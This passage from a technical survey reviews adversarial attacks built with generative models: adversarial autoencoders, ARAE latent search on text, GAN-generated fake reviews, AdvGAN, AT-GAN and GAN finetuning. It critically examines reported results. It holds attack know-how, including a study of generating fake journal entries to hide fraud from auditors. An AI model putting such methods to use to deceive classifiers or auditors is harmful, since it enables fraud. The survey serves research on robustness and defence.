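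Here p_d(x) is the distribution of real data and q(z | x) is the encoder. If q(z) equalled the prior p(z) and the reconstruction were perfect, decoding a random draw from the prior would be the same as picking a real input, encoding it and decoding it. The result would always look like real data. Real networks meet both conditions only approximately, so some random codes decode to inputs that don't look real.

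A variational autoencoder (VAE) fills its code space by adding a penalty to its loss instead of using a discriminator. Its encoder returns a distribution over codes for each input, and the penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as each distribution departs from the prior. Computing the penalty requires a formula for the prior, whereas a discriminator needs only samples from it, so Makhzani and colleagues could impose unusual priors, including one shaped like a Swiss roll. When they compared the two designs on MNIST with two-number codes, the VAE left several regions of the code space empty and the adversarial autoencoder did not. The evidence is a set of plots for one architecture, but it is relevant to an attacker because a random code from an empty region may not decode to a recognisable digit.

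The discriminator in an adversarial autoencoder has a simpler task than the one in a GAN, since it might classify codes of 20 numbers instead of images of 1,000 numbers. Makhzani and colleagues estimated how probable unseen MNIST digits were under each model, and got a log-likelihood of 340 for the adversarial autoencoder and 225 for the GAN. With a thousand times more samples, the estimates rose to 427 and 386. Because the estimates depend so much on the number of samples, they are weak evidence about which model's images look better.

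Labels make the design more useful for attacks. Makhzani and colleagues used a prior with ten clusters and gave the discriminator labels that matched each cluster to a digit. After training with 10,000 labelled and 40,000 unlabelled images, each cluster held one digit, and the same position in different clusters produced the same handwriting style, such as upright or tilted. An attacker could choose a cluster to set the intended label, then vary the style by moving within that cluster.

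This training doesn't use the target classifier f, so the attacker has to use f separately, either to search the latent codes or in a term added to the loss.

### Text has no imperceptible noise

An autoencoder converts a sentence into a continuous code, which an attacker can change by any amount before the decoder turns it back into words. This is useful because words can't be changed by small amounts. FGSM can change a pixel by 0.007 without anyone noticing, but there is no intermediate value between "sitting" and "standing". Every change to the words is visible and may break the grammar or reverse the meaning. Early text attacks erased or replaced words according to hand-written rules, or needed a person's help.

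The original adversarial autoencoder did not work well for this. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, trained one on short sentences with a normal prior, and it kept generating the same few samples. A VAE failed differently: its decoder ignored the code and wrote sentences without it. (They note that others later got an adversarial autoencoder to work on text with a spherical prior.)

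Their own model, the adversarially regularised autoencoder (ARAE), learns the prior along with everything else. A small generator turns random noise into codes, and these codes take the place of the draws from a fixed distribution. Training minimises

L_rec + λ · W(codes of real sentences, codes from the generator)

L_rec is the reconstruction loss. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the codes in one set would have to move to match the other set. Each round of training has three steps. First, the encoder and decoder learn to rebuild sentences. Then a network called the critic, which serves as the discriminator, learns to score the two sets of codes as differently as possible. Finally, the encoder and generator learn to reduce the difference between the scores.

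To measure variety, Zhao, Kim and colleagues trained a language model on 100,000 generated sentences and tested how well it predicted real ones. Its perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better, was 980 when it was trained on sentences from the adversarial autoencoder with a fixed prior, 82.2 with ARAE's sentences, 90.6 with an ordinary language model's and 27.4 with real ones. ARAE's sentences were therefore slightly better than the ordinary language model's on this measure, but they were less fluent. A model trained on real text gave them a perplexity of 44.3, against 18.8 for the language model's sentences. One ARAE sentence reads "A man in a tie is sleeping and clapping on balloons".

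A latent search also needs similar sentences to have similar codes. Zhao, Kim and colleagues tested this by swapping words in a sentence, encoding the scrambled version and measuring how much probability the decoder gave the original. With no swaps, a plain autoencoder had a lower loss than ARAE, 1.06 against 2.19. After four swaps, ARAE had the lower loss, 7.47 against 9.97. ARAE tends to return a natural sentence, though not always the right one. For example, it turned "Pets down the galloping street" into "Pets congregate down the street near a ravine". An attacker searching near a real sentence should therefore expect output that is probably grammatical but may not mean the same thing.

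### Searching near a real input with queries alone

Zhao, Dua and Singh used ARAE for their text attacks and an ordinary GAN for their image attacks. The inverter I is trained in the same way for both, by minimising

E‖g(I(x)) − x‖ + λ · E[d(z, I(g(z)))]

The first term is small when inverting a real input and generating from the result gives the input back. The second is small when generating from a random code and inverting the output returns that code. For text, x stands for ARAE's code of a sentence, so the sentence passes through two compressions, first to 300 numbers and then to 100. The attack looks for

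z* = the code z̃ closest to I(x) for which f(g(z̃)) ≠ f(x)

and returns x* = g(z*), which for text the decoder turns into words.

The basic search widens its range in shells 0.01 wide, trying 5,000 codes per shell for images or 100 for sentences, until the output from one of them changes the prediction. For one digit classifier, the average distance to such a code was 1.24, which would take about 124 shells, or 620,000 queries per image, to reach.

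The faster version starts with a wide range and works inwards. Whenever it finds codes that change the prediction, the closest becomes the new outer limit. When it finds none, it moves the inner limit halfway towards the outer one and samples the remaining band more densely. Once the band is narrow enough, it moves inwards in thin steps until it finds nothing in several steps in a row. Zhao, Dua and Singh report a fourfold speed-up with similar results, which would still mean well over 100,000 queries per digit. Both versions need only the predicted label, so they also work on a random forest, a set of decision trees that has no gradients to follow.

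The entailment classifiers in the next table take two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predict whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The attack changed only the hypothesis. The distances are averages over 100 digits and 1,260 sentences.

| Task and classifier | Test accuracy (%) | Average distance | Inputs for which this classifier's distance was largest (%) |
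|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, random forest | 90.45 | 1.24 | 22 |
| Digits, LeNet (a small neural network) | 98.71 | 1.61 | 78 |
| Entailment, averaged word vectors | 62.04 | 0.12 | 15 |
| Entailment, LSTM (reads word by word) | 69.60 | 0.14 | 18 |
| Entailment, TreeLSTM (follows the grammar) | 89.04 | 0.26 | 66 |

More accurate classifiers needed larger changes, and this pattern held across another 80 digit networks that differed in size, regularisation and training data. Zhao, Dua and Singh conclude that the distance can help evaluate a black-box classifier without labelled data.

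A larger distance doesn't always mean a more accurate classifier. A classifier that answers "neutral" to everything would never change its answer, so its distance would be infinite, yet it would get most pairs wrong. A perfect classifier would change its answer only where the true label changes, so the search would return only inputs it had classified correctly. Zhao, Dua and Singh acknowledge that they assume small changes preserve the class, and that larger changes sometimes don't. The assumption is least safe for the best classifiers, because they require the largest changes.

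In one example, the premise is "The man walks among the large trees" and the original hypothesis, "The man is lost in the woods", is neutral. The search changed TreeLSTM's answer to "contradiction" by producing "The man is lost in a bed". Many people would agree that this contradicts the premise, so the new answer may be correct. The weaker classifiers made clearer mistakes. For a premise about a man grilling, the LSTM correctly labeled "The man is walking his dog" as a contradiction, but it labeled "The person is walking a dog" as following from the premise.

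The translation experiment mostly avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on the original's label. Using Google Translate in October 2017, Zhao, Dua and Singh searched for English sentences with two active verbs, one of which was missing from the German translation. "People sitting in a living room eating" became people sitting in a "Wohnzimmeressen", a made-up noun that combines "living room" and "meal". Losing the verb is a mistake whatever sentence the search started from. In a second test, they looked for English sentences whose translation contained a chosen German word, such as "stehen" (to stand), but they say this reveals no weakness in the system.

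They also ran a small pilot study with people. For 20 digits, they showed one adversarial version made against the random forest and one made against LeNet, and collected 13 responses to each question. Respondents said that 88% of the first kind and 71% of the second looked handwritten, and in 87% of comparisons they found the random-forest version closer to the original. They judged the changes more natural than those of FGSM 78% of the time, although FGSM's results depend heavily on ε. For 20 sentence pairs, with four responses per question, the figures were:

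| Adversarial sentences made against | Grammatical (%) | Similar to the original (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 86 | 81 |
| TreeLSTM | 78 | 58 |

Participants were not asked which digit they saw or whether the hypothesis still had its original relation to the premise, so this small study measured naturalness but not label validity.

Each search still starts from a real digit or sentence and gives the attacker one adversarial version of it, so the method is a hybrid of perturbing real inputs and generating new ones from scratch.

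### Writing adversarial reviews from random codes

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020) generated film reviews without a source text. Their VAE takes a label as an extra input, so the attacker can choose whether to generate a positive or a negative review. It isn't an adversarial autoencoder, because its discriminators classify the reviews rather than the latent codes.

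They first trained the VAE on real reviews. To keep the decoder from ignoring the code, they gradually phased in the penalty on the codes and randomly hid some of the words that the decoder would otherwise copy from. They then trained the VAE further to do three things at once: rebuild real reviews, make the target classifier predict the wrong sentiment, and satisfy one discriminator per class that compared its output with real reviews of that class. A weight φ set the importance of fooling the classifier.

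The second objective requires gradients from the target classifier, f, so the attack is white-box during training. Gradients can't pass through the discrete choice of a word, so the researchers fed the classifier a weighted blend of word vectors instead. After training, the attacker can generate a new review from a random code and a requested sentiment, without the encoder or the target classifier.

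Ren and colleagues generated 50,000 reviews for each setting of φ and checked 100 by hand. They counted a review as valid if people read it as the requested sentiment and the classifier did not, which is stricter than label validity.

| Training data | Discriminators | Fooled the classifier (%) | Valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | Yes | 90.2 | 75 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | No | 94.1 | 15 |
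| IMDB | Yes | 93.9 | 73 |
| IMDB | No | 94.3 | 12 |

Without the discriminators, most of the attack's successes were false, although its success rate judged only by the classifier's answers was slightly higher. Ren and colleagues explain that the easiest way to get a "positive" review classified as negative is to add words like "bad", which make people read it as negative too. Even with the discriminators, roughly 15 to 20 of every 100 reviews fooled the classifier without being valid. Only 100 reviews were checked, so the validity figures could be off by eight or nine percentage points.

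The discriminators also made the reviews more fluent. Ren and colleagues report a "perplexity" of 2.79 with them and 7.32 without them on Rotten Tomatoes, but their formula leaves out the final exponential. If they used natural logarithms, the ordinary perplexities would be about 16 and 1,500.

They favor generation largely because it is fast, and they timed it while rewriting given reviews. Their model took 0.014 seconds per review, while TextBugger, an attack that misspells or replaces important words, took 0.05. But their model first needed about an hour of training on Rotten Tomatoes, and at 0.036 seconds saved per review, it would have to rewrite 100,000 reviews to make up that hour. This suits the attacker they have in mind, who wants to flood a system that monitors public opinion, but not one who needs a few hundred examples. The output was also varied, and they counted more than 70%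 of a sample of a million texts as unique.

### False accounting entries

Schreyer, Reimer and colleagues (2019) used an adversarial autoencoder in *Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting*. Their imagined attacker is an employee who wants to hide a fraud from auditors. Auditors use software to check a company's journal entries (records of individual transactions) with fixed rules, statistical tests and sometimes neural networks. The employee can't see how this software works, but can extract past entries from the company's system and train a model on them.

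Schreyer and colleagues trained one such model on 307,457 entry lines from one financial year at a real company. The encoder compressed each line to two numbers, and the prior was a grid of 25 normal distributions. After training, each cluster corresponded to an accounting process, such as automated payments or incoming invoices from suppliers. Within a cluster, changing the two numbers produced gradual changes in details such as the amount or the supplier.

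They then mapped the code space in steps of 0.0001, which would be about 400 million codes for a full square grid. They made one map of the attribute values each code decoded to and another of the discriminator's score, which they took as a sign of how well an entry would fit in with regular ones. In their example, the attacker samples only codes that score at least 0.568.

That score is a doubtful measure of normality. The paper's loss function trains the discriminator to give high scores to draws from the prior and low scores to the codes of real entries. An ideal discriminator would therefore score above 0.568 only where the prior is at least 1.3 times as dense as the codes of real entries. The threshold may keep the attacker out of the gaps between clusters, but it doesn't identify where real entries are most common.

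In the first of the paper's two example attacks, five smaller entries replace an invoice for $47,632.45, which exceeds the company's approval limit of $25,000. The entries add up to exactly the original amount, and every other attribute shown is unchanged. The five amounts are 5%, 10%, 25%, 20% and 40% of the total, to the cent. A neural decoder is unlikely to produce such round shares, so someone probably chose the amounts, and a fraudster could split an invoice this way without any model.

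The second attack disguises a payment that stands out because it went to a rarely used account. Adding 15 generated payments to the same account makes the original payment look less unusual. A generative model is more useful here because the new entries need believable combinations of amounts and departments. But they would also change the account's total, which auditors could notice when they compare the entries they receive with published figures.

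Schreyer and colleagues did not run any audit software on the entries, so they report no detection rate, and they describe their evidence as initial. The entries are only partly from scratch. The model decodes them from sampled codes, but the attacker fixes some attributes to match the entry that needs hiding. People have to vote on the labels of generated images, but a made-up transaction is false however it looks, so it only has to be plausible.

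### Few successors

Attacks that use adversarial autoencoders in the strict sense seem to be rare. Wiyatno and colleagues reviewed 29 attacks in 2019, including the search of Zhao, Dua and Singh, but their review has no entry for adversarial autoencoders. No prominent example seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Adversarial autoencoders are also used in defence. For example, *Hack Me If You Can* (2024) includes them among several types of autoencoder for detecting persistent intruders in computer systems.

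Similar recent attacks use VAEs or GANs. Two VAE attacks start from real inputs. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) describes one that adds noise to the code of a real table row. In *Learning to Look Benign* (2026), a VAE chooses which system functions to add to a real malicious program's import list so that the program resembles a chosen type of harmless one. To generate entirely new inputs, Nesmachnow and Toutouh searched the codes of a GAN, and *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (2026) applies AT-GAN's retrained generator to skeleton data. Diffusion models have since become another option for images and text.

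One likely reason is that adversarial autoencoders are hard to train. Many of Schreyer and colleagues' runs collapsed or failed to converge, and they had to try learning rates across several orders of magnitude. The main advantage of adversarial autoencoders over VAEs, fewer empty regions in the code space, is also of little use in a hybrid attack, because the search starts at a real input's code and stays close to it, where the decoder was trained. For text, large language models can now write fluent sentences, so an attacker has less need for a model like ARAE.

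## Can a GAN be trained to produce adversarial inputs directly?

The latent search starts over for every image and takes hundreds of gradient steps each time. An attacker can instead train a network once against the target classifier f, until the network's outputs fool f. After that, generating each adversarial input takes a single forward pass, or one run of the network from input to output.

By 2019, researchers had trained GANs to produce adversarial inputs directly, using small images. The main difficulty is keeping the images recognisable while training the generator to fool f. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced AdvGAN, which takes a real image and adds only a small perturbation. AT-GAN, by Wang and colleagues, starts from a random code and keeps its output close to what an ordinary generator would produce from it.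 Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, keep training the GAN against its discriminator as usual and add a reward for fooling f.

### AdvGAN: a generator of perturbations

AdvGAN's generator g takes a real image x and returns a perturbation g(x), so the adversarial image is x + g(x). Training minimises

L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

L_adv falls as f assigns a higher probability to the attacker's target class for x + g(x). L_GAN is the standard GAN loss, with a discriminator trained to distinguish x + g(x) from real images of the same class as x. L_hinge is max(0, ‖g(x)‖₂ − c), so it is zero until the perturbation's overall size exceeds a limit c. In the experiments, no pixel could change by more than 0.3 on MNIST, or by more than 8 of the 256 brightness levels on CIFAR-10.

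The discriminator is meant to keep the images realistic, but it also helped the attack. On MNIST, Xiao and colleagues report a success rate of 98.3% with the full loss and 91.1% without L_GAN, the discriminator's loss term.

Xiao and colleagues call the attack "semi-whitebox" because training the generator requires gradients from f, but generating adversarial images afterwards doesn't. If the attacker can only query f, they first train a local copy on its outputs and attack the copy. When the copy was trained only once, on ordinary images, the attack succeeded 30.7% of the time against one MNIST network and 10.3% of the time against a CIFAR-10 ResNet. Xiao and colleagues raised these rates to 93.4% and 78.5% by alternating between improving the generator and updating the copy with f's outputs on the new adversarial images, which kept the copy accurate on the kind of images the attack was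 producing.

AdvGAN was much weaker against adversarially trained networks. Xiao and colleagues trained the generator on an undefended network and tested its images on defended versions, because they assumed the attacker wouldn't know about the defence. Against MNIST networks trained on PGD examples, it succeeded between 5.6% and 12.6% of the time. Their black-box attack also took first place in Mądry and colleagues' public MNIST challenge by reducing the network's accuracy to 92.76%, which means the network misclassified about 7% of the images. With white-box access, AdvGAN reduced the accuracy to 88.93%, compared with about 93.7% for PGD.

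For larger photographs, they limited each pixel's change to 0.01 and fooled an ImageNet classifier on all 100 test images. Fifty crowd workers then saw each altered photograph beside its original for two seconds and picked the altered one as more realistic 49.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But most perturbations that small would be hard to spot in two seconds, whatever method produced them.

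### AT-GAN: retraining a copy of the generator

AT-GAN dispenses with the real image. Its first stage trains an ordinary generator g, without using f, alongside two other networks. A critic D gives each image a score instead of a probability, and an auxiliary classifier c predicts its label. The generator minimises

H(c(g(z, y)), y) − D(g(z, y))

where H is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that c gives to the requested label y. The generator therefore has to produce images that c recognises and D scores highly. The critic minimises

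D(g(z, y)) − D(x) + λ(‖∇D(x̂)‖₂ − 1)²

so it learns to score real images x above generated ones. The last part is a penalty that keeps the critic's slope near 1 at points x̂ between real and generated images, which makes training more stable. The classifier c learns from both kinds of image in the usual way.

In the second stage, Wang and colleagues copy g, fix the original and train only the copy, g*, against the target classifier. For an attack with target class yₜ, the copy minimises

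α · H(f(g*(z, y)), yₜ) + β · ‖g(z, y) + ρ − g*(z, y)‖₂

The first term rewards the copy when f predicts the target class. The second penalises the copy when its image differs from the one the original generator makes from the same code and label. A little random noise, ρ, loosens that comparison. This stage doesn't use the critic or the auxiliary classifier, so only closeness to g keeps the images realistic and preserves their labels.

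The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Model A, an MNIST network, after different kinds of training. "FGSM" and "PGD" mean adversarial training on those attacks, and "ensemble" means training that includes examples made against other networks.

| Attack | Ordinary training | FGSM | Ensemble | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100.0 | 92.6 | 85.1 | 5.9 |
| Latent search | 82.0 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 84.6 |
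| AT-GAN | 98.7 | 97.5 | 96.7 | 91.4 |

Against the undefended network, PGD succeeded every time, so retraining a generator could not raise the success rate. AT-GAN had its largest advantage over PGD on the network trained to resist PGD. But PGD could change each pixel by at most 0.3, and the defence was designed for attacks of that kind, whereas AT-GAN had no such limit. Robustness to small perturbations did not carry over to AT-GAN's images, and Song and colleagues found the same with the latent search.

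The comparison with the latent search is less informative. Song and colleagues replace every code that fails, so the search would score 100% here under their procedure. Wang and colleagues limited the search to 200 steps and apparently counted the failures, so the 84.6% depends partly on that limit.

AT-GAN's own rates depend on the intended labels being correct, because they count every image for which f disagrees with the intended label. Dunn and colleagues criticise the paper for assuming that every label is preserved, which they consider unlikely. In their own labelling study, people agreed with about 80% of the intended labels for images from their attack on a certified network.

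AT-GAN's images transferred moderately well to another network. Wang and colleagues tested images made against Model A on a different network, Model C. When neither model had a defence, PGD's images fooled Model C 97.5% of the time, AT-GAN's 65.3% and the latent search's 23.8%. Against a version of Model C trained on PGD examples, the rates were 4.1% for PGD, 17.2% for AT-GAN and 20.1% for the latent search.

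### How much time does the training save?

Wang and colleagues timed how long each attack on Model A took to produce 1,000 examples. PGD took 1.8 seconds, the latent search at least 2.5 minutes, and AT-GAN 0.2 seconds, not counting the time to train AT-GAN. The AdvGAN paper also leaves out its generator's training time, and reports less than 0.01 seconds per 1,000 examples for AdvGAN and 0.06 seconds for FGSM.

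The omission matters most when the alternative is already fast. AT-GAN saves 1.6 seconds per 1,000 examples compared with PGD, so the attacker would have to generate 2.25 million examples to break even on each hour of training. Compared with the latent search, about 24,000 examples per hour of training would be enough. The attacker also has to repeat the second stage, but not the first, for each new target classifier.

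Dunn and colleagues claim a speed-up of 400 to 2,000 times over the latent search, based on counting network passes instead of timing them. The search takes 100 to 500 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through both the generator and the classifier, while a trained generator needs one forward pass. AT-GAN's measured advantage of at least 750 times falls within that range, though neither figure includes training.

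### AT-GAN still perturbs an image

The attacker starts without a real image, but the distance penalty in the second stage makes each adversarial image a perturbation of a generated one. That penalty is a constraint, although Wang and colleagues describe their examples as generated "entirely from scratch without any constraint". They do acknowledge that their objective resembles that of perturbation-based attacks if β grows without limit.

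On MNIST, Wang and colleagues set α = 2 and β = 1, which makes the constraint loose. Suppose f gives the target class a probability of 0.01 for the original image. The first term is then 2 × 4.61 = 9.2, and the second, ignoring ρ, is zero. Now suppose the copy changes all 784 pixels by 0.3 and f gives the target class a probability of 1. The first term falls to zero and the second rises to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. The total is lower, so training would allow every pixel to change by 0.3, the most that PGD was allowed. The copy could also change fewer pixels by larger amounts, at the same total distance, and redraw part of the digit. Wang and colleagues observe that some adversarial images don't have the same shape as the originals.

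Dunn and colleagues object that such a penalty combines the drawbacks of both approaches. It stops the copy from exploring images far from those of the original generator, but doesn't guarantee that an output lies within a fixed distance of a realistic image. The attacker therefore can't assume, as PGD's users do, that the correct label is unchanged.

### Does the proof show that the images are realistic?

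Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that AT-GAN's images are "as realistic and diverse" as real data. They argue that the first stage can learn the distribution of real images exactly, and that the second stage barely changes it. Their theorem is that if the distance between g(z, y) and g*(z, y) is below ε for every code and label, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two generators' distributions approaches zero as ε does.

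The proof begins with a lemma that the divergence between two distributions is small if their densities differ by less than ε at every image. The density at an image measures how likely the distribution is to produce images near that one. To apply the lemma, Wang and colleagues state that the densities are close if the images g(z, y) and g*(z, y) are close, but this does not follow.

Two generators can produce almost identical images and still have an infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose each turns a one-number code z into a two-pixel image, with g(z) = (z, 0.5) and g*(z) = (z, 0.5 + δ). For every code, the two images differ only by δ in the second pixel. But g cannot produce any of g*'s images, because the second pixel of its own images is always 0.5. The divergence averages, over g*'s images, the logarithm of how much more probable each image is under g* than under g. Since g gives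 these images zero probability, the divergence is infinite for any nonzero δ and doesn't approach zero as δ shrinks. Real generators have the same problem, because their outputs also form a thin surface, and a slight shift can move every output off it.

(The lemma needs a further condition as well. If one density is zero where the other is small but positive, the two can be within ε of each other and the divergence can still be infinite.)

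Moving each image of g to its counterpart from g* takes an average distance below ε, so the two distributions are close in Wasserstein distance. But FGSM's images are also within ε of real ones, so their distribution is also close to the real one by this measure. Wang and colleagues argue that FGSM's images are not realistic. If they are right, a small Wasserstein distance is not enough to make images realistic.

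The attack's success also contradicts the theorem's conclusion. The undefended Model A misclassifies 0.9% of real test images and 98.7% of AT-GAN's images. If the two sets had almost the same distribution, it would misclassify about 0.9% of both. An attack that fools an accurate classifier nearly every time must draw its images from a very different distribution than the real ones, even if each image looks ordinary to a person.

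Their other evidence is a set of plots made with t-SNE, a method that places similar images near each other on a flat map. They mapped 5,000 real images with 5,000 adversarial ones. The classes stayed in separate groups when the adversarial images came from AT-GAN, but overlapped when the images came from other attacks. This is some reason to think that AT-GAN's 4s mostly still resemble 4s, but it can't show that the images are distributed like real ones.

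### Training for realism and misclassification together

Dunn and colleagues use the discriminator to assess realism throughout. Their generator's images can differ by any amount from those it used to produce, as long as they still look like real data of the requested class. Dunn and colleagues accept an image as adversarial if people can recognise it, even if it is not realistic.

They add a new loss to the GAN's ordinary one. For an untargeted attack on a generated image x̂ with intended label y, it is

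f(x̂)_y − max over c ≠ y of f(x̂)_c

where f(x̂)_c is the score that f gives to class c. The result is negative when some wrong class beats the intended one. For example, if f gives the intended 4 a score of 5 and its closest rival, the 9, a score of 2, the loss is 3. If training reverses the scores, the loss is −3.

When Dunn and colleagues simply added this to the ordinary loss and trained from scratch, training failed. They suspected that making an image adversarial tends to make it less realistic, and they checked this by comparing the gradients of the two losses at each step. They scaled both gradients to length 1 and took their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. For random directions in a space this large, the dot product would rarely be more than 0.001 from zero. During training it drifted towards −1, until almost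 any step that made the images more adversarial also made them less realistic.

To fix this, they first tried pretraining the GAN on the ordinary loss alone and then adding the adversarial loss, which they call finetuning. They reasoned that training should start in the small region occupied by realistic images, since adversarial inputs exist near almost every point. The gradients conflicted much less after this pretraining.

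They also changed how the losses combine. A plain sum keeps rewarding the generator for fooling f more and more strongly, even after f has already given the wrong answer. They therefore minimise a product,

s(l_ordinary) · s(l_adversarial − κ)

where s(l) = 2 + l if l is positive and 1 + eˡ if it is not. The constant κ adjusts the point at which an image counts as adversarial enough, and they set it to 0.

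Suppose the ordinary loss is 2 and the adversarial loss is 3. The product is 4 × 5 = 20. Once the image fools f and the adversarial loss is −3, the product falls to 4 × 1.05 = 4.2. Lowering the adversarial loss by another 3 would reduce the product by only 0.19, while lowering the ordinary loss by 3 would reduce it by 2.76. Either change would reduce a plain sum by the same amount. Using the product therefore puts more weight on making an image realistic once it already fools f.

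It is less clear that the function s works on the ordinary loss. The adversarial loss is zero where f's output flips. The ordinary loss comes largely from a critic's scores, and adding a constant to all of them wouldn't affect the critic's training, so a loss of zero doesn't mark the point where an image becomes realistic enough.

Even with both changes, the adversarial loss dominated training. Almost all of the generated images fooled f, but they were noticeably unrealistic and their true labels might have changed. Dunn and colleagues therefore introduced an attack rate, μ. Each training step uses the combined loss with probability μ and otherwise uses only the ordinary loss. At μ = 0.1, their setting for most experiments, an average of nine steps in ten train only for realism. A higher μ produces more images that fool f, but they look less real.

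The main targets were MNIST networks with certificates. Finetuning the generator worked for nearly every combination of intended and target label, although no generator produced a 0 that its target network classified as a 1. Dunn and colleagues also measured transferability with about 20,000 images per network. Images generated against an undefended network fooled four of the five certified networks less than 3% of the time, but fooled the fifth 48% of the time. The fifth network was certified at ε = 0.3 on 58.4% of test images, a larger ε than for three of the other four. Its guarantee against larger perturbations did not make it comparably resistant to generated images.

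### Can adversarial training stop a generator that keeps learning?

A defender can train the classifier on generated adversarial images. Dunn and colleagues tested this on the network design from Mądry and colleagues' MNIST challenge. In each round, they finetuned a fresh copy of the pretrained GAN for 5,000 steps against the current classifier, with μ = 0.4. They then added 80,000 of its images to the training set and trained the classifier on the enlarged set until its accuracy there was almost 100%.

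In the first few rounds, finetuning raised the share of images that fooled the classifier to over 80%. It still did so after 30 rounds, when the classifier had trained on about 2.4 million generated images. The classifier had learned to resist the earlier attacks, but each newly finetuned generator produced a kind of image that the classifier had not seen.

The latent search soon stopped working against the same kind of defence, when Dunn and colleagues trained a classifier on its images for 300 steps of 64 images each. They attribute this to the search always using the same generator. Once the classifier learns to correctly classify everything the generator produces near the codes being searched, the search can't find any more adversarial images.

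In the latent search test, however, the classifier trained at every step on images made against its current state, while in the finetuning test it stayed fixed as the generator trained against it for 5,000 steps. Adversarial training against PGD resembles the latent search test, and part of its strength probably comes from how quickly the classifier can adapt. A fair comparison of the attacks would require the classifier to keep training while the generator learns.

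The generated images' labels are also less certain to be correct here than in the rest of the paper. The attack rate was four times the usual setting, which favours fooling f over realism, and Dunn and colleagues report human judgements only for other target networks. If some of the images generated as 4s looked like 9s, the defender was training the classifier on wrong labels, and some of the attack's later successes were not mistakes by the classifier.

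The same doubt is greater for a later attack that deliberately gave up some realism. *AdvFoolGen* (Ding, Thakur and Li, 2021) trained a generator that takes a real image plus a layer of noise and returns a visibly different image, partway between an ordinary adversarial image and a fooling image. On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled an undefended network 68.5% to 78.4% of the time, less than any of the five attacks it was compared with. After adversarial training, it still succeeded 59.6% to 65.3% of the time, while the best of the other attacks succeeded 41.3% of the time. But Ding and colleagues concede that giving these images their original labels would be unfair to the defence, so they tried adding extra classes for them.

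### From digits to ImageNet

Finetuning lets the attacker start from someone else's GAN. Dunn and colleagues took published weights for BigGAN, a large generator of photographs in the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and finetuned them against an undefended ResNet-152. In the untargeted attack, over 99% of the generated images fooled the classifier within 40 gradient steps of finetuning, whereas training BigGAN from scratch takes about 100,000 steps.

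Targeted attacks were harder, typically taking around 100 steps before more than 10% of the images received the chosen label, such as "slug" or "church". Image quality also became much worse. The Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes, typically fell from 70 to 12. Dunn and colleagues compare this to going from slightly better than the best GANs of mid-2018 back to those of mid-2017.

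Some of the drop in the score may come from how the score is computed rather than from worse images. If the classifier used to compute it also classifies images made to fool ResNet-152 as slugs, the images will seem to cover fewer classes than they do. But ResNet-152 classified only a minority of the images as the target class, so this probably doesn't explain most of the drop. Dunn and colleagues speculate that longer finetuning would let the discriminator restore some of the realism.

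The experiment shows that finetuning a large GAN to fool a classifier is quick and takes little compute. But the paper reports no human labels for the ImageNet images, so we can't tell how many were still recognisable as the intended class. The classifier, ResNet-152, was also an easy target because it had no defence, and PGD fools undefended networks almost every time.

### What is still in use

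AdvGAN's idea has lasted the best of these. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, treats attacks based on trained generators as a separate category. The attacks it describes compare each adversarial image with a benign original, and their success depends heavily on the loss used to train the generator.

That loss has changed since AdvGAN. According to *NAT* (2025), early generators learned to make f give the wrong label, while most later ones learn to push apart a network's middle-layer representations of the original and altered images. This is meant to help the attack transfer to other networks, which may have similar middle layers. *NAT* extends this approach by attacking individual neurons.

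Later variants of AdvGAN also try to improve its transferability. *GE-AdvGAN* (2024) does so by editing the gradients that train the generator. Xie, Wu and He (2024) argue in *NODE-AdvGAN* that AdvGAN often changes images more than necessary and transfers poorly. Their generator alters the image over several small steps, much as PGD does, but a trained network sets the direction of each step. They also train it with a different limit ε from the one they use in the attack, because perturbations learned under a small limit often remain effective and transfer better when scaled up.

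In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) train a network that alters existing images in one pass. They calculate how many images it must process before the total computation, including training, is less than that of attacking each image separately.

Retraining a generator to work from random codes is much less common. The 2026 work on identity recognition from skeleton data uses AT-GAN's method, but no prominent GAN attack from 2025 or 2026 seems to build on the finetuning of Dunn and colleagues.

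## How do diffusion models generate adversarial inputs?

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs in recent attacks on image classifiers. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogues eighteen papers that use diffusion to attack an image classifier, and only four that attack text or language models. Whereas a GAN produces an image in a single pass, a diffusion model starts from noise and removes it over many steps, and the attacker can push the image towards misclassification at each step.

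### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Training starts with a real image x₀. A fixed procedure turns it into noise over T steps, often 1,000. Each step shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds a little random noise:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · η

Here η is a fresh draw of standard normal noise for every pixel, and βₜ is a small number that sets how much noise step t adds. (Diffusion papers usually write the noise as ε, which is also the usual symbol for the limit on a perturbation.) The steps combine into a single formula, so training can jump straight to any of them:

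xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · η

where ᾱₜ is the product of 1 − β over the first t steps. If β were 0.01 throughout, the image would keep 61% of its original strength after 100 steps and 0.7% after 1,000, when it would be practically pure noise.

A neural network receives xₜ and the step number and learns to predict η. Its loss is the squared difference between η and its prediction, η̂. To generate a new image, the trained network starts from pure noise and works backwards:

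xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · η̂) / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ · z

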